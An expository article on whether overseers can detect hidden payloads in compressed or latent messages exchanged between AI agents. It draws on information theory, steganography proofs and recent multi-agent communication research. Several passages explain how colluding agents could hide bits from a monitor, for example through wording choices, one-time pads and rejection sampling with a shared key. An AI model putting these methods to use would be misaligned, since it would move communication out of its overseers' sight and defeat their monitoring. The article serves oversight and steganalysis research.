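# Limits on Detecting Hidden Content in Compressed Messages Between AI Agents

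## What do agents send when they compress, and what does an overseer see?

Steganography is hiding a message inside another message that looks innocent, so that an onlooker does not suspect it is there. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect the hidden message. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) begins with an ancient example, Herodotus's account of how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' plans from a message under the wax of a writing tablet.

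An AI agent here is a program built on a large language model that works through a task in many steps. Developers increasingly run several agents together and let them hand work to one another. Every message between them takes time and costs money, which is a reason to compress it. Good compression, like encryption, makes a message look close to a string of random bits. To an overseer, meaning the person or program that inspects the messages, such a string may be a compact status report, but it may also carry a hidden payload, which is information for the receiver that the overseer is not meant to notice. Whether an overseer can ever certify that the message hides nothing depends a good deal on what the overseer can see and already knows.

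### Entropy and ideal compression

Suppose an agent sends one of eight equally likely status reports, such as "working", "waiting for input" or "disk nearly full". A twenty-character report takes 160 bits at eight bits per character. The receiver only needs to know which of the eight it is, so the two sides can number the reports from 000 to 111 and send three bits. Over a long run of reports, no lossless compression scheme, meaning one that lets the receiver recover each report exactly, can average fewer than three bits per report.

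That minimum is the entropy of the source, the average number of bits needed to describe a draw from it. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948 as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible messages and p is the probability of each. Eight messages, each with probability 1/8, have an entropy of exactly 3 bits.

Each of the eight three-bit strings appears one time in eight, so each bit is 1 half the time, whatever the earlier bits were. The three bits therefore have the same distribution as three tosses of a fair coin.

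Equal likelihood makes this look like a trick of the example, so change the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four reports at 1/64. The entropy drops to 2 bits. A code that reaches it gives the commonest report the single digit 0, the next 10, then 110 and 1110, and gives the four rare ones six digits each, starting with 1111. The first digit is 0 half the time. When it is 1, the second digit is 0 half the time, because 1/4 is half of what remains, and the pattern continues to the end of every codeword. The reports are now very unequal and the bits are still fair coin flips. This has to be so for an ideal compressor: any remaining bias or pattern in the output would be something a better compressor could use to shorten it further. (Some results need a more cautious measure, min-entropy, which looks only at the likeliest message. Here that message has probability 1/2, so the min-entropy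 is 1 bit.)

The output of real compressors is only approximately random. Hayashi (2016), in *Finite-Block-Length Analysis in Classical and Quantum Information Theory*, calls the belief that well-compressed data is uniformly random "folklore" and reviews attempts to prove it. Te Sun Han showed that, for a source that draws its symbols independently, the belief holds when departure from uniformity is measured per symbol. It fails under a stricter measure, variational distance, which determines how well the best possible test can distinguish the output from fair coin flips. Hayashi found that it fails because, for codes with a fixed output length near the entropy, the probability of a decompression error and the distance from uniformity add up to almost 1. A code that nearly always decompresses correctly therefore cannot also produce perfectly random output. According to *Second order asymptotics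 in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness*, completely uniform output requires over-compression. The shortfall is on the order of √n bits for a message of n symbols, which is a vanishing fraction of a long message, and detecting it requires exact knowledge of the source.

To compress ordinary text well, a program needs a probability for each next symbol given everything before it, which is what a language model computes. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurred, divides that slice in the same way for the next symbol, and continues to the end of the text. The output is a short binary number inside the final slice. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues,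 2023) gives the string "AIXI" as an example. The letter A has probability 0.45 and narrows the interval to 0–0.45, the letter I narrows it to 0.09–0.36, and the whole string ends up as seven bits. Probable text leaves a wide slice, which takes few digits to locate. Leaving rounding aside, the length stays within about two bits of the theoretical best for the probabilities used, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

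Delétang and colleagues measured how well such compressors work. The common program gzip reduced a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 32.3 percent of its original size, and the stronger LZMA2 reduced it to 23.0 percent. Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, reduced it to 8.3 percent, or about 0.66 bits per eight-bit character, even though it worked in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes while the other two were given the whole file. None of the three could compress random data, and their output was 100 percent of the original size or slightly more.

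The Chinchilla figure makes the compression look better than it is, because Wikipedia was part of the model's training data and the figure leaves out the size of the model itself, which is about 140 times that of the file. That size makes the method impractical for archiving a single gigabyte, but it adds nothing for two agents that already run the same model. The idea predates the experiment, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) lists how researchers have since used it: to evaluate models, select training data and build compressors.

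If the model's probabilities are wrong, the output is longer than necessary by the relative entropy between the true distribution and the model's, and some pattern remains in the bits. An overseer with a better model of the source might find that pattern, but the bits would probably look random to one with a worse model.

Ciphertext also looks random, but for a different reason. Suppose the sender and receiver share a key of three random bits that the overseer doesn't have. The sender flips each bit of the report wherever the key has a 1, so report 101 under key 110 is sent as 011. For any report, each of the eight possible outputs comes from exactly one key. Since all eight keys are equally likely, so are the outputs, even if the agent sends the same report every day with a fresh key each time. Practical ciphers use a short key for a long message and provide a weaker guarantee, which is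 that nobody without the key should be able to distinguish the output from random bits in a feasible amount of time. Cryptographers count any method that can do this as a break of the cipher.

So the string 011 might be the fourth status report, compressed, or an encrypted message about something else. Anyone with the code table can read the report, but they would need the key to read the encrypted message.

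### The prisoners' problem

The standard story about hidden communication comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who presented it in 1983 with arms treaty verification in mind. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's people carry every letter, and the warden insists on being able to read them. He would end the correspondence if a letter were obviously encrypted, so the prisoners have to hide their plan in letters that look ordinary.

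The sender and receiver in the story are the two agents, and the warden is the overseer. An innocent letter is a covertext, and one that carries a hidden payload is a stegotext. Anderson and Petitcolas add the usual assumption that the warden knows the full hiding method, so secrecy depends entirely on the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for ciphers in 1883. It is prudent because an overseer who is safe only against unpublished methods has little protection.

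*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the overseer's task as a statistical test of whether a message came from the distribution of covertexts or the distribution of stegotexts. A false alarm occurs when the overseer flags an innocent message, and a miss occurs when it lets a stegotext through. The overseer can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and at the extremes it can flag everything or flag nothing.

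An overseer who ignores the content of messages and flags 30 percent of them at random has a false alarm rate of 30 percent and a miss rate of 70 percent, which add up to 100 percent. If covertext and stegotext have identical distributions, the error rates of every possible test add up to 100 percent. A useful detector has to get the sum well below that, and on busy channels the false alarm rate must also be very small. If a system carries a million messages a day and ten of them hide something, a detector with no misses and a false alarm rate of 1 percent raises about 10,010 alarms, and someone has to look into the roughly 10,000 false ones as well as the ten justified ones.

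A passive overseer only reads the traffic and reports what seems suspicious, while an active one can change, delay or block messages, even without detecting anything. Anderson and Petitcolas recall postal censors who deleted lovers' X's from letters and shifted the hands of watches in shipments, in case either carried a hidden message. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, the recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased.

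### What agents exchange in 2025 and 2026

Agents mostly exchange text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) says that language models in existing designs communicate through text, including in MCP and A2A, the two protocols that developers use to connect agents with tools and with each other. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text that covers work up to July 2026, still treats natural language as the typical medium and notes that the resulting trace also serves as an audit log. Neither paper gives a percentage for how much of the communication is readable, so "mostly" is inferred from their descriptions.

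Going by the Chinchilla figure, more than nine tenths of the space in ordinary English prose is redundancy that a good model can predict. Summaries are nearly as redundant, because they save space by leaving content out and what remains is still prose. Shorthand cuts the redundancy itself, so a line such as "3/5 tests ok, cfg missing" is harder to predict, per character, than the sentence it replaces. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and Liu puts the most that a single token can convey at 15 to 17 bits. Text would reach that limit only if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely at every step, and it would then be gibberish to a human reader.

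Binary files vary more in how much they compress. A zipped archive is close to random apart from its headers, because the compressor has already removed the patterns it could find. How much uncompressed data shrinks depends on what kind of data it is. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, gzip reduced raw image patches to 70.7 percent of their size and recorded speech to 36.4 percent. It reduced the parameters of a small neural network only to 92.2 percent, and LZMA2 reduced them to 89.1 percent. An overseer who treated resistance to compression as a warning sign would therefore flag an ordinary model file.

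Some commercial systems already pass along material that the developer using them cannot read. OpenAI offers a mode in which a root agent creates subagents, sends them messages and waits for their results. Its example code prints each subagent's text under its name and carries encrypted reasoning forward for later turns. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI can replace its history with a "compaction" item that holds the key state and reasoning in fewer tokens. The documentation calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A sample response shows a user's request in plain text, followed by a string of encrypted characters. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar item and tells developers to pass it on unchanged.

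These items usually pass from a model to its own later turns rather than between two agents. They are still compressed messages from one run of a model to the next, and encryption makes them about as random as anything in this area. The provider has to decrypt them to use them, so in principle it can inspect content that its customers cannot. Keeping that content unreadable to users is a design choice. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the programs people use to run them, includes a field for an unencrypted summary that users can read.

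Agents depart further from text when they send a model's internal numbers. In each of its layers, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, for every position in a text. It also stores keys and values, two further sets of numbers that let it refer back to earlier positions without recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, serves as the model's working memory.

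*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass on this memory instead of writing. A model normally converts its last hidden state into a token and reads that token back in. A LatentMAS agent instead feeds the hidden state back in directly, after a small adjustment that brings it into the range of normal inputs, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. The next agent receives the whole cache, from every layer, and places it in front of its own. In a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, only the solver writes any text. Across nine benchmarks, the system used 70.8 to 83.7 percent fewer output tokens than agents that wrote to each other, ran at least four times as fast, and raised accuracy by up to 14.6 percent.

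Zou and colleagues also estimate how much text it would take to write out the hidden steps without losing information. Under an assumption about how models represent concepts, the text would need about 236 tokens per hidden step for a model with 4 billion parameters and 471 for one with 14 billion. They use this estimate to argue for efficiency, but it also roughly indicates how much an overseer would have to read.

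LatentMAS needs models whose internals match. Cache-to-Cache, built by Fu and colleagues, works between different models. A small trained network converts one model's cache into the other's internal format and merges the two caches. In one pairing, the exchange by text took 1,596 milliseconds, most of which the first model spent writing an 80-token explanation. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, and the first model wrote no text. On average across their tests, Cache-to-Cache was 2.5 times as fast as text and roughly 3 to 5 percent more accurate.

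These numbers have plenty of structure for anyone who knows where to look. Fu and colleagues found that the raw caches of two models lie far apart in the space of possible values, and that a translated cache lands inside the region the receiving model normally uses. Random numbers would not be expected to land there. A general-purpose compressor might still shrink caches very little, as gzip did with network parameters, though parameters are not caches and the comparison is loose.

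Liu contrasts the roughly 15 bits in a token with more than 40,000 raw bits in a single hidden state. If anything, the second figure is low, since 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each come to 131,072 bits. But this is raw capacity, not the amount of information a receiver can use. Liu warns that a richer payload can even harm the receiver when the two models do not line up.

Liu counted eighteen main methods for passing internal state between agents by mid-2026, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) already compresses that state by sending the cache of only one well-chosen layer. Most of this work remains experimental, partly because passing internal state requires full access to both models, which customers of closed commercial models do not have. Liu describes a division of labour in which agents use internal state among themselves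 and natural language wherever people need to check.

### Three overseers

How much an overseer can learn from any of these messages depends on more than the message itself. In the earlier example, the agent with eight equally likely reports might send 101, which stands for "disk nearly full".

An overseer who sees only bits can record the length and timing of each message and count how often each string appears. All eight strings will appear equally often, as they should, but they would also do so if the agents had stopped sending status reports and were sending ciphertext instead. A developer holding an encrypted compaction item is in this position, as is nearly anyone looking at a LatentMAS cache for now. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) points out that the positions a model produces in hidden steps are continuous vectors with no token attached, so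 there is no text to recover from them.

A second overseer can decompress the message and read it, which takes the right program if the message is a zipped file and no effort if it is plain text. This overseer learns that the agent reported a nearly full disk and can ask whether that makes sense at this point in the job. But reading the message can't establish why the agent sent this report and not another. If the two agents have agreed that "disk nearly full" means something else today, the decompressed message will still look normal. Reading one part of a message also doesn't verify the rest. Liu cites evidence from Brito and Baquero (2026) that checking only the visible text can miss tampering with a cache sent with it.

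The third overseer also knows what the message should say, because it has checked the disk. If the disk is half empty, the report is false. If the disk is nearly full, the agent had no freedom to choose a different report, so it could not use that choice to signal. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes an inspector of this kind, who decrypts each message and verifies that it is "precisely what he expected".

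Even that inspector can miss a hidden bit. Simmons imagines a cipher in which two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same correct message. The inspector decrypts whichever one was sent, finds the expected words and lets it pass, but the receiver gains one bit from seeing which ciphertext it was. To prevent this, the overseer must also require a canonical form, a single permitted way to write any given content, and check that the sender used it. This is easy to arrange for eight status reports but much harder for an agent's report on a week of programming, because the overseer would have to redo most of the week's work to know in advance what the report should say.

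## Does good compression leave room for a hidden message?

A canonical form stops the sender from choosing between different ways to write the same content. Good compression seems to do much the same without anyone enforcing it, because a compressor drops whatever the receiver could have worked out anyway. This should make messages harder to hide. For example, simple programs for hiding data in pictures overwrite the last binary digit of each pixel's value, which changes the picture too little for anyone to see. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that if nobody misses those digits, an efficient compression program might remove them, along with the hidden data. They also expect most hidden channels to be narrow, because a wide one would mean a lot of redundancy that somebody could have saved money by removing.

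An overseer who accepts this reasoning would tell agents to compress everything as much as they can. But Anderson and Petitcolas also give an argument that perfect compression would make it easy to hide a message.

### The perfect compressor

Anderson made the argument briefly in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* in 1996 and developed it in the 1998 paper with Petitcolas. If a compressor removed all redundancy from audio recordings, every string of, say, a million bits would have to be the compressed form of some acceptable recording. If half of the strings stood for nothing, a better compressor could make every file one bit shorter. A sender could then feed a million bits of ciphertext to the decompressor and get a recording that sounds like any other. The receiver would compress the recording to recover the ciphertext, then decrypt it with the key.

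The payload takes up this entire recording rather than being hidden in part of it, so further compression cannot make the recording smaller. In *Asymptotically Optimum Perfect Universal Steganography of Finite Memoryless Sources*, Balado and Haughton (2014) restate the argument as a duality. Decompressing a message hides it and compressing the result recovers it, so an ideal lossless compressor would also hide messages undetectably at the highest possible rate.

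Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that hiding a message is an interesting practical problem only where compression is inefficient. They write that hiding will usually be "either trivial or impossible, depending on the context" where compression is efficient.

They also warn that this is not a rigorous proof. A random string of n bits might decompress to a valid object only rarely, with a probability such as 1/n. For a million-bit file that is one chance in a million, and the overseer would find garbage nearly every time. The compressor would still be excellent by the usual standards, because it would waste only log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, of the file's million bits, which is too small a loss to show up in results stated in bits per symbol. But the caveat matters less if the sender can keep trying, since encrypting the same text afresh gives a new random string. The sender would need about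 a million attempts on average, which is practical for a computer.

Real file formats do leave gaps, since not every string of bits is valid. Gzip uses a format called DEFLATE, in which each block of data opens with one bit that marks whether it is the last block and two bits that give its type. A bug report on Java's standard library, OpenJDK's *JDK 8332529*, cites the rule that type 11 is reserved and therefore invalid, which rules out a quarter of all random strings. Another type holds uncompressed data. According to documentation in the code repository of Skia, a graphics library, such a block states its length, followed by the same number with every bit flipped, as a check for errors. Random bits pass this 16-bit check one time in 65,536, so nearly all of the quarter of random strings that open with this type also fail. In total, almost exactly half of all random strings fail within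 the first few bytes.

The uncompressed type is useful because no lossless compressor can shorten every input. The *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification* (1996) gives a counting argument for this. There are fewer short strings than long ones, so there aren't enough short strings to represent every long one. Some data therefore has to be stored as it is, with a few bytes of overhead.

Decompressors built on language models have far fewer gaps of this kind. Running arithmetic coding backwards turns practically any string of bits into text, and if the bits are random, the text follows the model's probabilities. *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding* (2025) describes this as a key idea in hiding messages with language models. The encrypted bits replace the random numbers the model would otherwise use to sample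 its next token.

Anderson thought that the warden could detect hidden messages only because perfect compression is not feasible. It is still not feasible for recordings of the outside world. But if an agent's honest messages are sampled from a language model, the model's probabilities are the true distribution of those messages, and anyone with the same model, prompt and settings can compress them almost perfectly.

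### One hundred status reports

Whether the trick works depends on who is watching. Suppose the agent from the earlier example sends 100 status reports, each one of eight equally likely messages encoded in three bits, for a total of 300 bits. It could instead send 300 bits of ciphertext about something else.

An overseer who sees only bits has nothing to go on, since both versions look like 300 fair coin tosses.

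An overseer who has the code table can decode the ciphertext into 100 reports, because each of the eight three-bit strings stands for a report. If real reports are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the next, the fake sequence has exactly the same distribution as a real one, so decompressing it doesn't help the overseer detect the hidden message.

Real status reports would hardly be independent. Suppose an agent repeats its previous report nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. An honest run of 100 reports then contains about 89 repeats, while the decoded ciphertext contains about 12, so anyone who counts repeats will see the difference. However, three bits per report is no longer good compression, because the entropy of each new report has fallen to 0.75 bits. An ideal compressor would shrink the whole run to about 77 bits. If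 the agents used that compressor, 77 bits of ciphertext would decompress into a run with about 89 repeats, like an honest one. Better compression would therefore reduce the payload from 300 bits to 77, but it would also make the payload undetectable to this overseer.

The overseer who has checked the facts is much more likely to detect the ciphertext. A random block matches the true report one time in eight, so about 12 or 13 of the 100 reports will be right by luck, and the chance that all of them are right is 1 in 2³⁰⁰. This overseer doesn't need to check every report, because one spot check exposes the ciphertext with probability 7/8, and the chance that ten all miss it is about one in a billion.

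Spot checks are much less effective against a small payload. If the agent replaces a single report and leaves the other 99 true, ten random checks include the replaced one only one time in ten and catch it a little less than 9 percent of the time, but that payload is only three bits long.

### Replacing and adding

The agent in this example gives up its reports to send the payload, so its receiver gets 300 hidden bits and learns nothing about the disk. Two accomplices who don't care about the job can accept this, but a receiver that needs the reports to do its work will start to make mistakes, which someone may notice even without looking at the messages.

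Balado and Haughton note that a picture or a sound can match a model's statistics exactly and still make no sense, which would look suspicious to a human overseer. Text from a language model usually makes sense, but it can still be false, for example if it reports progress on work that nobody did.

To keep the reports true and send a payload as well, the agent has to add something to the message. Anderson and Petitcolas describe the effect in terms of entropy. If the payload looks random, the entropy of the stegotext equals the entropy of the covertext plus the entropy of the payload:

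H(S) = H(C) + H(E)

A message that carries 300 bits of reports and a 100-bit payload needs 400 bits of entropy, so it must have room for 100 bits beyond the reports. If the agents write the reports in words and each report has two possible wordings, such as "disk nearly full" and "disk almost full", an agent can signal one bit per report by choosing between them.

If honest agents always write "nearly", the first "almost" reveals the hidden message. If they choose either wording at random, their messages already have an entropy of 400 bits, of which 100 are useless to anyone. The agent can then use its payload to determine the wording, and the total stays at 400 bits. Anderson and Petitcolas list this as one of two ways to stay hidden, in which the payload replaces some of the covertext's entropy. The other is to keep the payload much smaller than the overseer's uncertainty about that entropy.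 Here the payload replaces only a free choice that carried no information, so the reports stay true. An overseer who knows that the disk is nearly full finds nothing wrong, as in Simmons's case of two ciphertexts for one correct message.

Lossless compression does not close this gap, because it has to reproduce the exact text and therefore uses 100 bits to record which wording was chosen. Only a lossy scheme, which preserves the meaning but not the wording, would bring the message back down to 300 bits.

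Rewriting ordinary text succinctly before compressing it can make the result much smaller. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text that language models had written. Arithmetic coding alone reduced it to about 7 percent of its original size. When they asked a model for a succinct rewrite first, the compressed result was below 4 percent. Nearly half of the original compressed text had therefore encoded things the rewrite left out. Some of this was probably content, but much of it must have been wording, which a sender is free to choose.

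The two intuitions conflict partly because "redundant" has a different sense in each. In Shannon's sense, the redundant part of a message is what one can predict from the rest. Anderson and Petitcolas use the word for bits that a sender can change without the overseer noticing. The last digits of a picture's pixel values are redundant in their sense, but most of those digits are noise, which is nearly as unpredictable as data can be, so they are not redundant in Shannon's. A lossless compressor has to keep them, and only lossy compression, such as JPEG, can discard them. Predictable bits are a bad place to hide anything from a competent overseer, because changes to them stand out.

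The room for a hidden payload depends on how uncertain the overseer is about the message, and lossless compression does not change that uncertainty. A form letter of 8,000 bits that the overseer knows by heart is entirely redundant and has no room for a payload. The 300 bits of independent status reports have no redundancy, and every bit can carry a payload past an overseer who has only the code table. If this overseer gets access to the machine and the reports have a single permitted wording, that room disappears, although the messages are the same. Anderson and Petitcolas do not explain which contexts make hiding trivial and which make it impossible, but these two cases fit their description well.

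*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition for audits. The distribution of messages determines how much private information they leak only if the facts of the task already determine either the honest message or the rest of what the sender knows.

### Hiding without a key

In all of these cases the agent encrypted its payload first. Cachin remarked that hiding a message by compression alone, without a key, is not perfectly secure. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the overseer has the same compressor as the agents, so it can compress each message as the receiver would and inspect the output.

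Suppose the agent puts 37 characters of unencrypted English into the 300 bits. In the standard eight-bit code for English text, the first bit of every character is 0. In an honest report, each of those 37 bits would be 0 half the time, and the chance that all of them are 0 is 1 in 137 billion. Even an overseer who sees only bits could find this pattern and then read the text. If the agent compresses the English first, the pattern mostly disappears, but the overseer can still try common decompressors until one produces sentences. Encrypting the text with a fresh random key as long as the payload prevents the overseer from recovering it this way.

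But the key only makes the payload look random. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) presents hiding schemes that are perfectly secure without a key, assuming the hidden bits are already indistinguishable from coin tosses. The overseer can extract the hidden bits from any message in these schemes, but it would also extract random bits from an innocent message, so it cannot tell a payload from noise.

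Ryabko and Ryabko agree that the sender will normally need a key to get such bits, so Cachin's remark still holds for any payload that starts out as readable text. But the sender and receiver needn't have agreed on a secret beforehand. The sender can encrypt the payload with a public key that the receiver has published, and only the receiver's private key can decrypt it. The security is then computational, which is weaker than perfect security. An overseer therefore cannot rule out hidden payloads by making sure that two agents never had a chance to exchange a secret.

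### Whom imperfect compression helps

No compressor in use is ideal, not even the language models that clearly beat gzip on Wikipedia. Rinberg and colleagues reduced the size of a language-model compressor's output by roughly another half by adding adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on one kind of text.

No one knows how much further the output could shrink. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how many bits four open models need to encode the next character of a text, given different amounts of the preceding text. Shannon had interpreted his experiments with human guessers as showing that the benefit of more context levels off at around 100 characters. For web text, Scheibner and colleagues found that the number of bits was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, and three of the four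 models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. Only poetry seemed to level off. They consider it possible that the number of bits per character keeps falling towards zero as the context grows, though slowly. An overseer who reads a whole conversation can therefore predict the next message better than one who sees it in isolation, which leaves less uncertainty in which to hide a payload.

Real compressors are imperfect and leave traces in their output that ciphertext lacks, which helps the overseer tell the two apart. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (Mancini, 2021) reports that the usual statistical tests consistently failed to make this distinction. A classifier trained on examples did much better, classifying about 82 percent of 512-byte fragments and 92 percent of 8-kilobyte fragments correctly. This is evidence that compressed files are not the random strings that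 the theory assumes. The classifier would not help much with the hundred status reports, which fill only 38 bytes and come from a code that is already ideal if the reports are independent. Even the 8 percent error rate on the larger fragments is far too high for a channel that carries a million messages a day.

Compression takes computing time, so most users stop well short of what is possible. Anderson and Petitcolas expect a sender who does a little more work than a normal user to find some narrow channels in the redundancy that remains, but they add that the overseer may be willing to do even more work. Anderson's earlier paper similarly warns that the overseer might have a better model of the source than the sender and receiver do.

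Suppose two agents hide a payload in text that follows the probabilities of a general language model, while honest agents in the same job write text that the adapted model predicts much better. An overseer with the adapted model will see that the suspect messages take more bits to encode than honest ones. If the agents have the adapted model and the overseer has only the general one, the overseer has no such signal. In Rinberg and colleagues' scheme, the sender and receiver share a set of adapters to save bits, so two agents could gain this advantage without intending to hide anything.

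Hidden content that escapes detection when a message is sent may also be found later with better tools. Anderson and Petitcolas worried that a pirate might use the technology of 2047 to examine a music recording from 1997 that contained a hidden copyright mark. Agents that hide content face the same risk, because an overseer who keeps old messages can test them again whenever a better model comes out. This can help the overseer find out what happened, but it comes too late to stop it.

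A sender must also be able to exploit the overseer's uncertainty, and high entropy doesn't guarantee that. Ryabko and Ryabko proved that some sources are so complicated that any scheme for hiding a steady fraction of bits in them must grow exponentially in complexity with the length of the message. In 2008 they thought that human writing and photographs were probably such sources. Their result may well still make it hard to hide messages in text that people write. It gives little assurance about agents whose messages come from a language model, because the sender has a working description of the source on the same machine.

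Agents could even remove the traces that reveal real compressors. Hayashi had shown that optimal lossless compression with a fixed output length does not quite produce uniform bits. *Coding Schemes for Achieving Strong Secrecy at Negligible Cost* (Chou, Vellambi and colleagues, 2015) proved that a short random string, or seed, shared by sender and receiver can fix this without making the output noticeably longer. For sources that draw their symbols independently, the seed must grow faster than √n for a message of n symbols, but slightly faster is enough. For a million symbols √n is 1,000, so the seed is tiny compared with the message. A source that is already uniform, like the eight equally likely reports, needs no seed.

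Chou and colleagues wanted uniform output for a legitimate purpose, to protect confidential messages on noisy channels with almost no overhead. But when agents use the seed, their honest compressed messages become practically as random as ciphertext, which leaves no difference for a classifier like Mancini's to detect. The seed is also a secret shared by the two agents, and unless they hand it over, an overseer cannot tell from the messages whether they use it to make their compressed output uniform or to encrypt something else.

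## What has been proved about undetectable hiding?

The hundred status reports suggest that two agents can hide a payload without leaving a trace. Proving this requires a definition of "undetectable" that covers every test an overseer might run, including tests nobody has thought of yet. Cachin's paper supplied such a definition, and most of the later theorems build on it. These theorems mostly favour the sender, but a few describe channels in which hiding takes a lot of resources or is practically impossible.

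### Cachin's bound

Cachin uses relative entropy to measure how far the distribution of stegotext, S, lies from the distribution of covertext, C:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x))

The sum runs over all possible messages x. This is the same quantity that gave the average number of extra bits needed to compress text with the wrong probabilities. If honest agents write "nearly" and "almost" equally often, while an agent with a payload writes "almost" 60 percent of the time, the relative entropy is ½ log₂ (0.5/0.4) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.6), or about 0.029 bits per report. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if D(C‖S) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

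To see what ε means for an overseer, consider that every test ends in one of two verdicts, flag or pass. Let α be the false alarm rate and β the miss rate. On covertext the overseer flags with probability α and passes with probability 1 − α. On stegotext it flags with probability 1 − β and passes with probability β. These two pairs of probabilities have a relative entropy of their own:

d(α, β) = α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β)

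The overseer computes its verdict from the message, and no computation can increase relative entropy. Sorting messages into two groups can hide differences between the distributions but can't create them. So d(α, β) ≤ D(C‖S) ≤ ε for every test, however sophisticated or slow.

An overseer that never raises a false alarm has α = 0. The first term of d is then zero, the second is log₂ (1/β), and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^(−ε). With ε = 0.01, the miss rate is at least 0.993, so the overseer catches at most 7 stegotexts in 1,000. Accepting some false alarms doesn't help much. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent and the same ε, the detection rate is at most about 2.7 percent, while flagging 1 percent of messages at random would catch 1 percent of stegotexts.

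The bound for α = 0 cannot be improved in general. For example, a sender could follow the honest distribution except that 0.7 percent of the time it sends a message no honest agent would ever send. Its relative entropy is 0.01 bits, and an overseer that flags only those messages catches it 0.7 percent of the time.

A small ε protects one message much better than a long conversation. If messages are independent, their relative entropies add up. The agent that slightly prefers "almost" reaches 2.9 bits after 100 reports, and a thousand messages at 0.01 bits each come to 10 bits. At 10 bits, Cachin's bound no longer rules out a test on the whole batch with no false alarms and a miss rate as low as 1 in 1,024, though such a test may not exist. Only perfect security avoids this problem, because each message then adds zero relative entropy.

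Perfect security is easy when covertext consists of uniformly random bits, as it does when agents send the output of an ideal compressor. The sender can use a one-time pad, as in the earlier three-bit example. It takes a fresh random n-bit key and flips each bit of the n-bit payload where the key has a 1. Exactly one key turns a given payload into a given string, so each of the 2ⁿ strings has probability 2^(−n), whatever the payload is. Stegotext therefore has the same distribution as covertext, and D(C‖S) = 0. Even an overseer that has unlimited computing power, keeps every message and knows that the payload is one of two particular sentences can do no better than guess.

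The key must be as long as all the payloads the agents ever hide, combined. If they use the same key twice, the overseer can XOR the two stegotexts (flip the bits of one wherever the other has a 1). This cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two payloads, which is not random if the payloads are ordinary text.

Two parties who share no secret cannot hide anything securely from an overseer with unlimited computing power (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004, *Public-Key Steganography*). If such an overseer knows everything the receiver knows, it can read whatever the receiver can read. The keyless schemes of Ryabko and Ryabko are no exception, since they assume a payload that already looks random.

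### A short key against a limited overseer

Agents that exchange messages all day would soon use up a one-time pad, so a short, reusable key is more practical. But Cachin's definition is too strict for such a key, because an overseer with unlimited time could try every key. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford replaced it with a computational definition in *Provably Secure Steganography*, first presented in 2002 and published in full in 2009.

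They describe detection as a game. The overseer knows the hiding method and everything the two agents have sent so far, can sample innocent messages that might come next, and chooses the payload. The only things it doesn't know are the key and the result of a coin toss that determines whether it receives stegotexts carrying that payload or innocent messages of the same length. It may ask for many of these before it guesses. Its advantage is the probability that it answers "stegotext" when given stegotexts, minus the probability that it gives that answer when given innocent messages. In Cachin's terms this is 1 − β − α, and an overseer that guesses at random has an advantage of zero. The scheme is secure if every overseer with a feasible running time has a negligible advantage. "Feasible" means that the time grows no faster than some power of the key's length, and "negligible" means that the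 advantage shrinks faster than one over any such power.

Hopper and colleagues proved the main theorem: if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample innocent messages, the sender can hide a payload securely in any channel with enough randomness. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function, which takes a key and a message and returns bits that look random to anyone without the key.

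Their simplest scheme hides one bit. The sender draws an innocent message, and the pseudorandom function labels it 0 or 1. If the label matches the bit, the sender sends the message. If not, it draws another and sends that one whatever its label. Suppose an honest agent sends a given message with probability p. The sender sends it as a first draw with probability p/2, because half of all labels match, and as a second draw also with probability p/2. The total is p, the same as for an honest agent. This calculation assumes truly random labels. If the labels are pseudorandom, an overseer that noticed a difference could also tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, which is supposed to be infeasible.

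The receiver computes the same label and gets the right bit with probability ½ + ¼ × (the probability that two draws differ). Two draws from eight equally likely status reports differ seven times out of eight, so the receiver gets the right bit about 72 percent of the time, and the agents can make errors as rare as they want by repeating the bit. But if the facts and a canonical form allow only one message, the two draws never differ, and the receiver is right only half the time. The theorem therefore requires that, in every run of some fixed number of messages, at least one has a probable alternative.

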